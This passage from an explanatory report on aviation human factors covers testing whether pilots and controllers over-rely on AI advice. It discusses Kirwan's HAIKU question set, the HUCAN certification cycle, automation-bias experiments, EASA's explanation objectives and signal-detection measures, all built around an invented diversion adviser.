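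| Acceptance criterion | At least 90% of crews reject the wrong ranking; at most 10% reject a correct one | Crews check in at least 80% of the exercises, and no less often in the last three than in the first three | At least 95% of crews stop using the ranking within 60 seconds |
| Reason for the criterion | Matches the share of errors that the safety argument assumes crews will catch | A falling rate would suggest that correct advice is teaching crews not to check | Leaves about seven minutes to compare the airports by hand |
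| First repair to consider | Show each runway's status and the age of the data beside the ranking | Put the facts needed for a check on the same page | Make the warning more prominent, then settle which pilot acts on it |

The test for over-reliance measures whether the crew checks the adviser's rankings, mainly in the nine exercises where those rankings are right, because a single wrong ranking would show only whether the crew caught that error. The wrong ranking in the last exercise helps show whether the checks are effective, since a pilot can glance at the weather out of habit and take nothing in.

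The test is still artificial. Ten diversions in two days are far more than most airline pilots would fly in a year, and pilots in a simulator expect trouble. If checking declines even there, the manufacturer has good reason to worry, but finding no decline is only weakly reassuring.

The warning criterion has a different weakness. A manufacturer could easily pass it with an adviser that warns loudly at the slightest uncertainty. In service, crews might get so many unnecessary warnings that they stop responding to them. The test should therefore present warnings at the rate expected in service, or the manufacturer should set a separate limit on false ones.

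### Kirwan's 165 questions

In *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, Kirwan (2025) offers design teams a much longer list, with 165 questions in eight areas. Barry Kirwan works at EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, and developed the set within HAIKU. The areas are human-centred design, roles and responsibilities, sense-making, communication, teamworking, errors and failure management, competencies and training, and organisational readiness. (The counts that he gives for the subcategories add up to 167, so one of the figures must be slightly off.)

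To derive the questions, he first narrowed the subject to machine-learning assistants for pilots and controllers, leaving out large language models because he reads EU law as barring them from safety-critical systems. He then reviewed about seventy years of human factors research under 17 headings and considered what each implied for AI. For example, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in the 1980s that automation leaves people with the tasks it cannot do, including taking over when it fails. Her argument is one of the ideas behind his question about whether a person has enough information to take control safely when the AI unexpectedly hands it back.

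Kirwan also drew on CS 25.1302, SESAR's human performance assessment process, the AI Act and EASA's AI guidance. Of his requirements, 51 overlap with the EASA guidance. He admits that his choice of themes is somewhat subjective and rests on his four decades in aviation, nuclear power and petrochemicals. Another specialist might have produced a noticeably different list.

In the preprint of the same paper, Kirwan gives three reasons for using questions instead of instructions. The questions are mainly meant to support designers, not to serve as a regulator's certification tool. Nobody yet knows the best way to do many of these things, so he would rather raise an issue and let the team find an answer. He also thinks questions engage people more than statements do.

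Eighteen of the questions concern competencies and training, nine on new competencies and nine on new training needs. Examples in the preprint include whether working with the AI will become a competency requirement, whether licences will change, whether teams have identified and reduced the risk of skill loss, and whether simulator exercises will show what AI failure looks like. Some of the most relevant questions for the diversion adviser are under errors and failure management instead. They include whether users have seen examples of incorrect AI advice in simulation training, and whether they have enough displays without AI processing to check the actual situation for themselves.

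These questions are more specific than EASA's provision on training syllabuses, but a team can answer most of them with a yes and a short justification. For example, the team can answer yes to the question about examples if pilots have seen three examples of wrong advice, even if those pilots would accept a fourth piece of wrong advice. To turn that question into a test, the manufacturer could show crews the three examples and then measure how many reject a ranking that is wrong in a different way.

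### What the design teams did with the questions

Kirwan applied the set to three HAIKU prototypes between December 2023 and January 2025, usually in a full-day session with each design team. FOCUS helps a single pilot recover from a sudden shock such as a lightning strike. It detects the pilot's startle response from measurements such as heart rate and highlights the instrument the pilot should look at next. ISA suggests the order in which aircraft should use a single runway and carries out a change itself if the tower controller does not object within a short time.

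The third prototype, COMBI, closely resembles the invented adviser. It proposes up to three airports when bad weather rules out both the planned destination and the alternate. According to Kirwan, this takes it less than a minute, while a crew needs 12 to 15 minutes. It considers the airline's maintenance contracts and the passengers' onward journeys as well as fuel and runways. Pilots can change its priorities and ask why it made its choices. Kirwan places it at Level 2A/2B, above the invented adviser, because of this negotiation.

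For each question, the teams answered yes, no, not applicable or "to be decided", and wrote a justification. The FOCUS review raised 27 issues for possible design changes or further tests. As pilots had suggested, the team added spoken callouts such as "vertical speed" to back up the visual highlighting. Other refinements concerned how FOCUS shows whether it is on or off, how to measure workload, and whether its prompts could interfere with other alerts in an emergency. Many of the questions on training and organisational readiness had no answer yet because it was too early in the design.

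The teams found the exercise useful and "even provocative", according to Kirwan. This is evidence that designers will work with the list and that it leads to changes, but not that the changes make flights safer. Kirwan reports no comparison with a team that used a shorter list or none, so it is unclear how many of the 27 issues an ordinary design review would have found.

Some of the answers also show how easily a broad question can be answered with a yes. One entry covers both whether users trust the AI without over-trusting it and whether anyone teaches them to recognise its malfunctions or bad judgement. The recorded answer is yes. According to the justification, the pilots and controllers knew the assistants were prototypes and so did not over-trust them, but nobody had taught them to recognise abnormal behaviour. If each question had covered only one duty, the answer about teaching would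 have been no.

Another question is whether people can detect the AI's errors and intervene. The answer is again yes, because pilots noticed when something was wrong, usually due to a database error. Kirwan does not report how many errors occurred or how many the pilots missed. If the team learned of errors mainly from pilots who noticed them, it would tend to overestimate the detection rate. The preprint describes one case in which FOCUS stayed on when it should have switched off, and the pilots noticed. A plausible but wrong list of airports would probably be much harder to spot.

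### The HAIKU sequence

The questions are the first stage of a longer assurance process. In *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024) adapted this process from the toolkit of an earlier EU project and applied it to ISA, using a previous version of the question set that had 160 questions in nine areas. A human factors specialist leads the review together with the design owner, an AI developer and at least one pilot or controller who has tried the prototype. Each analysis usually takes one to five days, plus preparation.

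After the requirements review, the team draws an operations sequence diagram, which shows what the person and the AI each work out and do as a scenario unfolds. For the diversion adviser, the diagram would start with the adviser collecting airport data and end with a pilot entering the route. It might show that the adviser refreshes its ranking every five minutes, while a crew can spend eight minutes discussing one ranking. A designer who looked only at the finished display could easily miss this.

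The team then works through the diagram to find possible failures. Kirwan and colleagues name three methods for this:

- SHELL considers how procedures, equipment, the environment and people affect one another.
- HAZOP, which comes from the chemical industry, is a structured group review of how an operation could deviate from its intended course.
- STPA looks for unsafe interactions across the whole system, including its human operators.

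Their SHELL analysis of ISA covered four scenarios. In one, ISA loses its connection to the controller's display, so the controller keeps seeing an old sequence. In another, aircraft from a flying school appear without notice and ISA does not include them. The other two involve a sudden change of sequence and a handover between controllers. The team proposed different kinds of fixes. For the unannounced traffic, it wanted a new function that would place the controller's manually created entries in the sequence. For the handover, it proposed adding a short briefing on ISA to the existing checklist.

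Next, pilots or controllers use the prototype in simulations of realistic scenarios. HAIKU ran two rounds of simulations for FOCUS, so the team could use the second to test changes prompted by the first. Kirwan reports that FOCUS helped startled pilots regain awareness and control quickly, though he gives no figures in the paper.

The first three stages work well for finding scenarios but much less well for deciding what counts as good enough. In the ISA review, the team answered yes when asked whether the display makes it clear that a problem has been resolved, but added that the arrows marking a new sequence might need to be more visible because some participants had missed them in the first simulation. If the team had set a criterion in advance, such as 95% of controllers noticing the change within ten seconds, it could have decided whether too many participants had missed the arrows.

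### How HUCAN differs

HUCAN is aimed more directly at certification. According to CORDIS, the main intended users of HUCAN's certification method include EASA, national authorities and air navigation service providers. The project also produced separate guidelines for developers.

The project began by reviewing existing and emerging certification approaches. Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues' *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation* reports a "human gap", meaning that these approaches tend to treat trust and human-technology interaction as abstract principles instead of building them into certification. The paper calls for clear criteria, enforceable standards, and assessments early enough to change the design. The review covered EASA's AI guidance, and its conclusion fits the vague training provisions there fairly well.

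The later HUCAN paper turns this into a cycle. The team sets the scope and criteria, describes the people and equipment involved, identifies the conditions that can vary, and builds critical scenarios. It then assesses the design, compares the results with the criteria, and either changes the design or moves on to a more mature version. If the results are too uncertain, the team gathers better data or improves its methods and assesses the design again. The adviser's manufacturer may need to do this if nine out of ten crews reject the closed runway, because ten crews are too few to tell whether the design meets a 90% criterion.

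HUCAN is also broader than Kirwan's set in some respects. It covers ten performance areas, including safety, liability, security and environmental sustainability, and offers 15 assessment methods. Some of these are familiar from HAIKU, such as HAZOP and simulation with human participants. Another is the "Wizard of Oz" study, in which a person secretly plays the AI. The adviser's manufacturer could use this method to test how crews respond to wrong rankings before it had a working model.

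| | Kirwan's set and the HAIKU sequence | HUCAN |
|---|---|---|
| Main users | Design teams | Authorities and service providers, with guidelines for developers |
| Form | 165 questions, followed by task analysis, failure analysis and simulation | A seven-step assessment cycle with a choice of methods |
| Acceptance criteria | Generally left to the team | The team must define them at the start |
| Specific questions on AI errors and training | Many | Few; the team must derive them |
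| Result of a poor finding | A design change or a further test | A redesign, or a better assessment if the result is uncertain |

The two approaches complement each other. A manufacturer can use Kirwan's questions to identify which aspects of wrong advice to consider, and HUCAN's cycle requires it to state what performance it would accept. But HUCAN does not set the thresholds, so a manufacturer could follow every step and still choose a lenient one. HUCAN is also still a research proposal, and Lanzi and colleagues write that it needs further use cases to mature.

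### Do measurable questions crowd out important ones?

One objection to this approach is that a manufacturer that has to produce measurable results will tend to pick whatever is easy to measure. The closed runway is a convenient test because it depends on one fact and has a clear right answer. A real ranking might be wrong because the adviser gave slightly too much weight to fuel and too little to an approaching storm. Experienced captains could disagree about such a case, so the manufacturer would be tempted to leave it out.

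Kirwan gives some support to this worry, although he does not raise it as an objection to his own questions. He notes that there is no straightforward measure of how easily a crew can make sense of a confusing situation. In his view, the best available evidence comes from realistic simulations that combine measures of situation awareness and aircraft performance with a discussion afterwards. He also thinks that understanding complacency may require simulations lasting months instead of days, and manufacturers with deadlines are unlikely to run these voluntarily.

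Simulator tests may also never show how fear of legal liability affects a pilot's decisions. Kirwan describes a legal double bind in which, after an accident, a court may ask why a pilot followed faulty AI advice or why she rejected good advice. A captain who fears having to justify a rejection may accept a ranking that she would have questioned in a test, where nothing was at stake.

The objection is stronger against numerical thresholds than against testable questions in general. A testable question needs a result that would count as failure, but that result doesn't have to be a percentage. Lanzi and colleagues allow qualitative assessments of responsibility and liability, and they want their approach to go beyond ticking boxes. As a crude test, the manufacturer could interview captains about whether they would feel free to reject the top airport on a real flight. It could decide in advance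 to count the design as failing, and revise the procedure, if several of them said they would worry about having to defend the decision.

This does not help with effects that take years to appear, or with errors that nobody has thought of. For these, the manufacturer should keep a list of the questions it could not test, why it could not test them, and what in-service data might eventually answer them. Kirwan's "to be decided" answers already serve part of this purpose. An authority that received the list could at least see what the tests did not cover.

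Leaving the requirements vague would not ensure that important questions are properly tested either. Over-trust is clearly important, yet the HAIKU teams answered yes to that question based on evidence from pilots who knew they were using a prototype.

### Redesign, procedure or training?

When crews fail a test, the manufacturer needs to know why before it chooses a fix. Suppose four crews in ten accept the airport with the closed runway. If most of them never saw the notice because it was three pages from the ranking, the display needs to change. If both pilots saw that the data were old but each thought the other was checking the notices, a procedure could assign that check to one of them. If the crews read the notice but misunderstood an abbreviation, training might be enough, although spelling the word out would probably be cheaper.

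Training is a tempting answer in all three cases because it doesn't require changing the equipment. When a manufacturer is testing a nearly finished adviser, adding a new display may take months of engineering and further approval work, while adding a slide to a course takes an afternoon. Kirwan warns that if human factors specialists join a project late, training is the only significant thing they can still change. He calls training people to operate a poorly designed system a poor design strategy.

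The history of the field supports him. According to Kirwan's preprint, people generally believed before the Second World War that training, professionalism and strength of character could prevent mistakes. During the war, Alphonse Chapanis, a US Army lieutenant, showed that much "pilot error" came from cockpit layout. In some aircraft, the landing gear control was next to the bomb release, and even capable, well-motivated crews confused the two. Better design reduced such errors.

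Automation bias may be especially hard to correct through training. Kirwan cites research by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who found complacency and automation bias in both experienced and inexperienced users, and he concludes that training does not easily fix them. Pilots can be taught to check the notices every time, but after months of correct advice from the system they may gradually stop. A runway status shown beside each airport is there on every flight and available to every crew that uses the aircraft, however well they were trained.

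Redesign can also create problems. An extra alert can distract the crew from a more urgent one, as the FOCUS team recognised, and a longer list of facts beside each airport can make the important one harder to find. Retraining the model on better data may remove one error and introduce another. No display can warn of a problem that nobody has detected, so crews also need to know in general how the adviser can fail, and to practise building a shortlist without it.

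A reasonable rule is to consider redesign first and to accept training as the main fix only when the manufacturer can explain why changing the system or the procedure would not work or would make something else worse. The certification evidence should include that explanation beside the test result. If the manufacturer chooses training, the syllabus should include the exercise used in the test, so that airline crews get the preparation the test result depends on.

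Testing earlier gives the manufacturer more freedom to change the design. Kirwan uses NASA's technology readiness levels, a nine-point scale from early concept to proven operation, and places most questions about competencies and training at level 7 or later, when the design is stable. This makes sense for planning courses, but it is too late to discover that crews cannot recognise a wrong ranking. The manufacturer should test whether they can at levels 5 and 6, when it has a working prototype and can still rearrange the display.

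After any repair, the manufacturer has to repeat the test with new crews and a different missing fact. The original crews know about the closed runway and would probably look for it even if the repair had no effect.

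## How do pilots and controllers recognise wrong AI advice?

Pilots and controllers recognise wrong advice by comparing it with something else, such as another display, a radio call or their own idea of the right answer. This counts as recognition only if they make the comparison before committing to the advice and reject the advice because of what is actually wrong with it. To do this, they need a reason to check, information independent of the advice, some knowledge of the system's limits, and time.

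A wrong ranking looks just like a correct one, so a captain will check it only out of habit, because a procedure requires it, or because the result surprises her. She also needs a source that doesn't rely on the adviser's data. If the weather page and the ranking use the same three-hour-old report, they will agree, and comparing them will only make her more confident in the ranking.

A captain who knows the AI's limits can better decide what to check. If she knows that it ignores other traffic, for example, she can ask a controller how busy the airport is. Knowing only that the AI can be wrong would not help her choose a check. Checks also take time. With ten minutes, a crew might call the controller, compare two runways and read the notices, but with two minutes they may have to pick one of these.

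### How easily can a crew detect the error?

Some wrong recommendations are much easier to catch than others. The table sorts them by what the crew could compare them with.

| Type of wrong advice | Example from the diversion adviser | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Implausible | The top airport is beyond the range of the remaining fuel | Ordinary professional knowledge |
| Plausible but contradicted by other data | The top airport looks ideal, but the notices list its runway as closed | The notices, if a pilot opens them |
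| Plausible with no independent check | The adviser underestimates the danger of a wet runway in a crosswind, and no other source on board covers the combination | Nothing in the cockpit, and perhaps nothing on the ground |
| Omitted warning | The weather at the chosen airport gets worse, and the adviser does not flag it | The crew's own monitoring |

The type of wrong advice depends on the cockpit as well as on the advice. If the manufacturer adds a display of crosswind limits for wet runways, the dangerous ranking in the third row becomes the type that other data contradict. An airline could cause the opposite change by replacing its separate weather service with the one that feeds the adviser, even if the model stays the same.

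When crews have no independent way to check for an error, training can do little beyond teaching them to keep enough fuel for a second choice. Omitted warnings are also hard to recognise, because the screen shows nothing to disagree with and the crew have to notice that something is missing.

### EASA's five error types

EASA's 2024 concept paper uses five classical categories of human error: commission, omission, slip, lapse and mistake. They classify the end user's errors rather than the AI's, and one wrong ranking by the AI can lead to several kinds of user error. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, applied the same five categories to aviation incidents. She focused on how people detect errors in time, which she said had received less attention than prevention.

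| Error type | EASA's account of how AI could contribute | Example with the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | The user trusts an output without critically evaluating it | The captain accepts the airport with the closed runway |
| Omission | The user thinks the system will do a task that is really the user's | Each pilot assumes that the adviser reads the runway notices |
| Slip | The user has more outputs to acknowledge and approve, so wrong actions matter more | The captain means to choose the second airport but selects the first |
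| Lapse | The user comes to rely on the AI and forgets to look up relevant information | The first officer stops opening the weather page |
| Mistake | The user misinterprets or misapplies the AI's solution, or ignores other information | The crew read "suitable" as covering the brake failure they have just had |

The word "omission" can be confusing here. In most experiments on automation bias, an omission error means failing to respond to an event because the automated aid did not announce it. A clear division of tasks may prevent the misunderstanding that EASA describes, but a captain can know that watching the weather is her job and still stop doing it.

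The categories also overlap. A captain who accepts the closed airport without opening the notices has made an error of commission, but one could also call it a lapse or a mistake. A designer therefore cannot tell what to fix from the label alone.

After the categories, EASA sets out Objectives HF-26 to HF-30 on managing end-user errors, which it developed mainly for Level 2 systems. Under HF-26, designers should test with users and analyse likely errors, which could reveal a tendency to accept bad rankings. But EASA's suggested methods for detecting and tolerating errors mostly concern faulty inputs, such as letters in a number field. A format check would not catch a captain's choice of a closed airport, because the input is correctly formatted.

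### Experiments with older automation

The best-known evidence on pilots comes from the 1990s. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with electronic displays fly simulated flights in which the automation gave them opportunities to make errors of omission and commission. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes trials from this line of research, in which pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco and the crew-alerting display showed a false engine fire warning. While preparing the pilots, the researchers had reminded them that five other indicators of an engine fire were available.

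Nearly all of the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They had independent information and knew they should use it. However, pilots train to act quickly on a fire warning, so the result may exaggerate how readily they would accept a ranked list of airports.

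Mosier and colleagues also tried to make pilots check more by holding them accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. In a later analysis of the same data, pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Because the researchers did not assign that feeling at random, it may be more common among careful pilots.

They also found that pilots describing how they had made their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A captain who says after a simulator session that she checked the runway notices may sincerely believe it even if she did not. Testers should therefore record which pages she opened, and preferably where she looked, and use the interview to explain those records.

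Aviation Today mentions a separate study in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment automatically sensed the aircraft's state. Both results suggest that the aid can change what pilots decide, not just how quickly they decide.

### How much worse is it than having no aid?

To know whether an aid causes errors, researchers need a comparison group without one. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes such an experiment with 80 students. They followed a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told the students with the aid that it could be wrong but the gauges and map were always accurate.

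The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, or about 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed this advice 3.92 times on average, or about 65% of the time, and nearly a quarter of them followed it all six times.

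Overall, students still performed better with the aid, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it. Average performance can therefore improve even if performance drops sharply in the few cases where the aid is wrong. For the diversion adviser, better choices in 94 diversions might not make up for six serious errors, so the manufacturer has to report results for correct and incorrect advice separately.

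Skitka's second experiment tested three remedies for over-reliance on an automated aid, using 144 students. Some worked alone and others in pairs, with the second student also monitoring the display while doing multiplication problems. Half saw the word "Verify" beside every recommendation. The experimenters told one group that they could check the aid, another that they must, and a third that they must because people tend to over-rely on such aids in specific ways.

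Neither the second person nor the prompt made a significant difference. Students who had learned about automation bias made fewer commission errors, following an average of 2.59 of the six bad recommendations (about 43%), compared with 3.84 in the first group. Those who were only told to verify averaged 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. None of the instructions reduced omission errors. It is unclear how far these results apply to airline pilots, who have far more practice in checking each other.

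### The form of the advice

Three other studies used professionals and varied the kind of help they received. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave airline pilots one of three versions of a route-planning tool. The simplest version let pilots sketch their own routes, while the most automated one proposed a complete route. When the proposal was poor, pilots who received it were more likely to choose a poor plan than pilots who had worked out their own.

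*Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) reports a simulator study of how pilots handle ice on the aircraft. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that described the icing, and nine had a command display that told them how to respond. Both displays helped when their information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, both groups did worse than the pilots with no aid, and the drop was particularly large with the command display.

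The diversion adviser is more like a command display, though a mild one, because it puts one airport at the top. A status version would show each airport's weather, runway and fuel margin and let the crew rank them. Sarter and Schroeder's result suggests this version would lead to fewer bad decisions when the data are wrong, but crews would lose some of the speed that makes a ranking attractive.

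Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced controllers with a tool that predicts conflicts (pairs of aircraft that will come too close). The tool improved their performance and reduced their workload when it was reliable. When it was imperfect, controllers detected a particular conflict better without the tool than with it. For a controller, this is equivalent to an omitted warning. The aircraft were still on the radar display, but controllers with the tool had less reason to search for conflicts themselves.

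### Does the evidence apply to learned systems?

All of these experiments used older automation or aids whose errors the researchers had scripted. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* describes automation bias as a serious problem for AI systems too, with examples of harm ranging from false legal accusations to deaths. These examples support the general concern, but they don't show how often pilots would detect wrong AI advice in a cockpit.

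The AIR-DA and HAIKU trials described earlier do not fill that gap. The AIR-DA study looked at factors such as trust and workload, and Kirwan gives no miss rate for HAIKU.

Crews probably face the same problem in recognising wrong advice whether it comes from a trained model or a fixed formula. A captain sees a ranked list and remembers how well earlier lists turned out, and she may not know or care which kind of system produced it.

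The errors themselves may differ more. In Skitka's experiments, the gauges were always right and always contradicted the bad advice, and the errors appeared at a steady rate. An adviser trained by machine learning would tend to make more errors in situations where it had little training data. A crew might therefore see its first wrong ranking in rare conditions, when they also have little experience to compare it with. An adviser built on a language model could also give a fluent, specific reason for a bad choice. The percentages from the older studies are therefore useful as warnings, but they are poor estimates to use in a safety assessment.

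### What EASA expects of explanations

For Level 1B systems such as the adviser, EASA's Objectives EXP-10 to EXP-17 cover what the system should explain, to whom, and when.

| Objective | What the applicant should do | Possible result for the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-10 | Characterise the need for explanation for each relevant output | Explain why an airport is missing, as well as the order of the list |
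| EXP-11 | Present explanations clearly and unambiguously | Show "needs 1,750 m, has 2,100 m" instead of "good runway" |
| EXP-12 | Make them relevant enough for the user to assess the output | Show which facts the adviser used and where it got them |
| EXP-13 | Set the level of detail to suit the task, the situation, the user's expertise and their trust | One line in an emergency, more during cruise |
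| EXP-14 | Let users adjust the detail where the system allows customisation | A setting for short or full reasons |
| EXP-15 | Define when the explanation will be available | Show it before the crew enter the route |
| EXP-16 | Provide an explanation or more detail on request | A page behind each airport |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that the explanation is valid | Give the reason that actually moved the airport up the list |

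EXP-12 comes closest to helping crews recognise wrong advice. EASA suggests that a relevant explanation might include the system's goals, the assumptions behind its training, its usual way of reasoning, the circumstances it considered, any trade-offs, and its sources. In the closed-runway case, the circumstances and sources would help most. A captain who sees that the adviser used no runway notices knows to check them. Learning that fuel had a weight of 40% would help her understand the ranking slightly better, but she still wouldn't know about the closure.

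EASA suggests no means of compliance for EXP-17, and a valid explanation can accompany wrong advice. The adviser's explanation might be that the airport is close, has a long runway and is near a hospital. All of that could be true and be the real basis of the ranking even if the runway is closed.

In its guidance on EXP-13, EASA observes that users who trust the system might accept a less detailed explanation. If a manufacturer therefore shortened explanations for trusting crews, the crews least inclined to check the advice would have less information to check it with. EASA also warns that a long explanation takes up attention in an emergency, so showing everything isn't a good answer either.

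Experiments outside aviation give mixed results. In their review of earlier work, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, report that explanations can reduce over-reliance in some conditions but often encourage blind trust, even among experts. A likely cause is that people don't think about them very hard. One remedy is to show the recommendation only after users have made an initial decision of their own. This works, but users dislike it, and they get no help while they are making that first decision. Most of the studies also used lay people and simple, artificial tasks. (Showing the system's confidence is another option, and it depends on that confidence being accurate.)

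### A test with diversion advice

Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to the invented adviser. They recruited 32 professional pilots, each of whom flew three scenarios alone in an Airbus A320 simulation, with a tablet that listed the surrounding airports. Eight pilots used each of four versions:

- The baseline showed runways, weather, fuel and flying time, without AI support.
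- The recommendation version ranked the airports in an emergency and marked up to three as the best.
- The continuous version gave no recommendations but highlighted possible problems at each airport in yellow or red, including during normal flight.
- The combined version gave the highlights in normal flight and added recommendations in an emergency.

In the scenario that tested over-reliance, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, which has good ground connections. But many other flights to Hamburg would also divert there, and the system didn't account for traffic. Pilots who asked air traffic control about Hanover learned that it was running out of capacity.

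| Version | Chose Hanover | Avoided Hanover and gave traffic as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The last column is the better measure of recognition, because two pilots in the baseline group avoided Hanover without mentioning traffic. By that measure, pilots with the combined version did as well as those without AI support. Pilots who received only recommendations did worst. The two in that group who thought of traffic had ignored the recommendations and generated their own options.

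The groups are very small. Zhang and colleagues compared each AI version with the baseline, and only the recommendation version led to significantly more over-reliance (p = 0.02 in a one-sided test). The estimated risk was six times the baseline, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.92 to 39, which just includes 1, or no difference. They did not test the AI versions against one another on this outcome. Applying the same one-sided test to those comparisons gives p values of about 0.30 for recommendations against continuous support and 0.16 for recommendations against the combined version. The study therefore gives some evidence that recommendations can make a missing fact harder to notice, but only weak evidence about which alternative is better.

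Most of the pilots who received recommendations seem to have lacked a reason to think about traffic at that moment. Lack of time doesn't explain the result, since the scenario was not urgent and decision times did not differ significantly between the versions. The pilots could also get independent information by radio, and the researchers had told them that the AI ignored anything not shown in the table.

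The continuous version had a different problem because its highlighting could influence pilots' choices without recommending anything. The system marked slightly wet runways in red, including Berlin's. Pilots considered the condition harmless, but many found the colour hard to ignore, and some tended to favour airports without highlights.

In the second scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, and the system recommended Casablanca. Four pilots in an earlier focus group had said they would prefer Faro or Tenerife, so the researchers expected some resistance. But 31 of the 32 pilots in the study chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight without AI support, mostly because it was about ten minutes closer. Without those eight as a baseline, a tester who had classed Casablanca as wrong advice could have reported almost universal automation bias.

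### What do pilots want explained?

Zhang and colleagues' interviews suggest that pilots care less about how an AI system works than about what its figures cover. Seventeen of the 32 pilots asked what exactly the system considered, such as whether the fuel at the destination included the final reserve and whether the stopping margin allowed for a technical failure. Only three asked why it had made a recommendation, and four asked how it weighted its criteria. These findings fit the part of EXP-12 about circumstances and sources much better than the part about reasoning.

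Supporting the pilot's own reasoning did not necessarily slow decisions. In the medical scenario, pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds sooner on average than those with recommendations alone, although the evidence for this difference was weak (p = 0.073). Many had already picked Casablanca as a precaution during normal flight, so the recommendation confirmed their plan. This preparation helped less after an interruption. In the engine-failure scenario, pilots first spent several minutes dealing with the engine, and by then the aircraft had moved and they had to reorient themselves.

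Besides its size, the study is limited because it did not test pilots in pairs, although airline crews work in pairs, and because its recommendations came from a manually tuned scoring formula, not a trained model. It still gives manufacturers good reason to test a version without a ranking before assuming that the ranking helps.

### Better judgement or more suspicion?

A manufacturer could get crews to reject more wrong rankings by telling them that the adviser is often wrong, but they would probably reject more correct rankings too. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports a similar effect in student pilots, who complied less with a traffic display's alerts as it gave more false ones.

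Signal detection theory separates better judgement from greater suspicion. Count a rejection of wrong advice as a hit and a rejection of correct advice as a false alarm. The measure of discernment, called sensitivity or d′ ("d prime"), is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. If crews reject correct and wrong advice equally often, d′ is zero, however suspicious they are. A second measure, the criterion c, is minus half the sum of the z values of these two rejection rates. It is positive when crews tend to accept advice and negative when they tend to reject it.

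Suppose crews see 20 wrong and 40 correct rankings, and the manufacturer repeats the test after a general warning about AI errors. All the numbers are invented.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rankings rejected | 14 of 20 (70%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Correct rankings rejected | 4 of 40 (10%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| z(hit rate) | 0.524 | 1.036 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | −1.282 | −0.674 |
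| Sensitivity d′ | 1.81 | 1.71 |
| Criterion c | 0.38 | −0.18 |

Sensitivity did not improve, and the change in c shows that crews became readier to reject advice, whether it was right or wrong. The warning would look successful if the manufacturer reported only the first row. If crews had rejected 17 of the 20 wrong rankings and still only four of the 40 correct ones, d′ would have risen to 2.32.

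The fall from 1.81 to 1.71 is not by itself evidence of a real change, because with so few rankings each value has a standard error of about 0.4, and more if the same crew supplies several of the answers. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% makes d′ infinite, so analysts usually add 0.5 to each count of rejections and 1 to each count of rankings before calculating d′.

More scepticism can still be worthwhile. If the adviser is wrong in one diversion in 1,000, the warning raises the chance that crews catch that error from 70% to 85%, but it also raises the number of good rankings they reject from about 100 to 250. An authority might accept that trade if crews who reject a good ranking just choose another safe airport, but it looks much worse if each rejection uses ten minutes of fuel.

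In Skitka's experiment on instructions, students who had learned about automation bias followed fewer bad recommendations. The main measures did not include how often students wrongly rejected good recommendations, so the instruction may have taught them to check the gauges or only made them less willing to follow any recommendation.

### Design questions for the adviser

The evidence raises several questions that a manufacturer could test with airline pilots or, for a traffic tool, with controllers. The thresholds are illustrative.

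1. When the adviser ignores a relevant fact, such as traffic, do crews who see the ranking think of that fact as often as crews who see only the airport data? The design fails if they think of it less often.
2. For each type of wrong ranking that could cause serious harm, can crews find a contradicting fact in a source that doesn't use the adviser's data, within the time they would have in flight? If such a source doesn't exist, the design fails before the simulator session starts.
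3. After the assumed training, can pilots say what each figure covers and which facts the adviser leaves out? The display or the course needs work if more than one pilot in ten thinks that the ranking accounts for runway closures when it does not.
4. Do explanations increase d′ compared with the same ranking without them? An explanation fails if crews accept more wrong rankings with it, even if they like it.
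5. If crews name their own preferred airport before they see the ranking, do they reject more wrong rankings without rejecting more correct ones? The procedure fails if they run out of time.
6. When the weather at the chosen airport gets worse and the adviser gives no warning, do crews notice while they still have fuel for another airport? The design fails if they notice less often than crews without the adviser.
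7. When a conflict-prediction tool misses one conflict in busy traffic, do controllers find it as early as they would without the tool? The tool fails if they find it later, even if their average performance improves.

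## How is trust in AI advice calibrated and measured?

Trust in AI advice is calibrated when a person's expectations of the system match its reliability in the situation at hand. A captain should expect more of the diversion adviser when it compares dry runways in calm weather than wet runways in a strong crosswind. Researchers measure trust and reliance separately because trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour.

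### Calibration, resolution and specificity

The standard account, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Beliefs about the system shape this attitude, which in turn shapes the person's intention to rely on the system. The person then acts on that intention unless something such as workload or lack of time prevents it.

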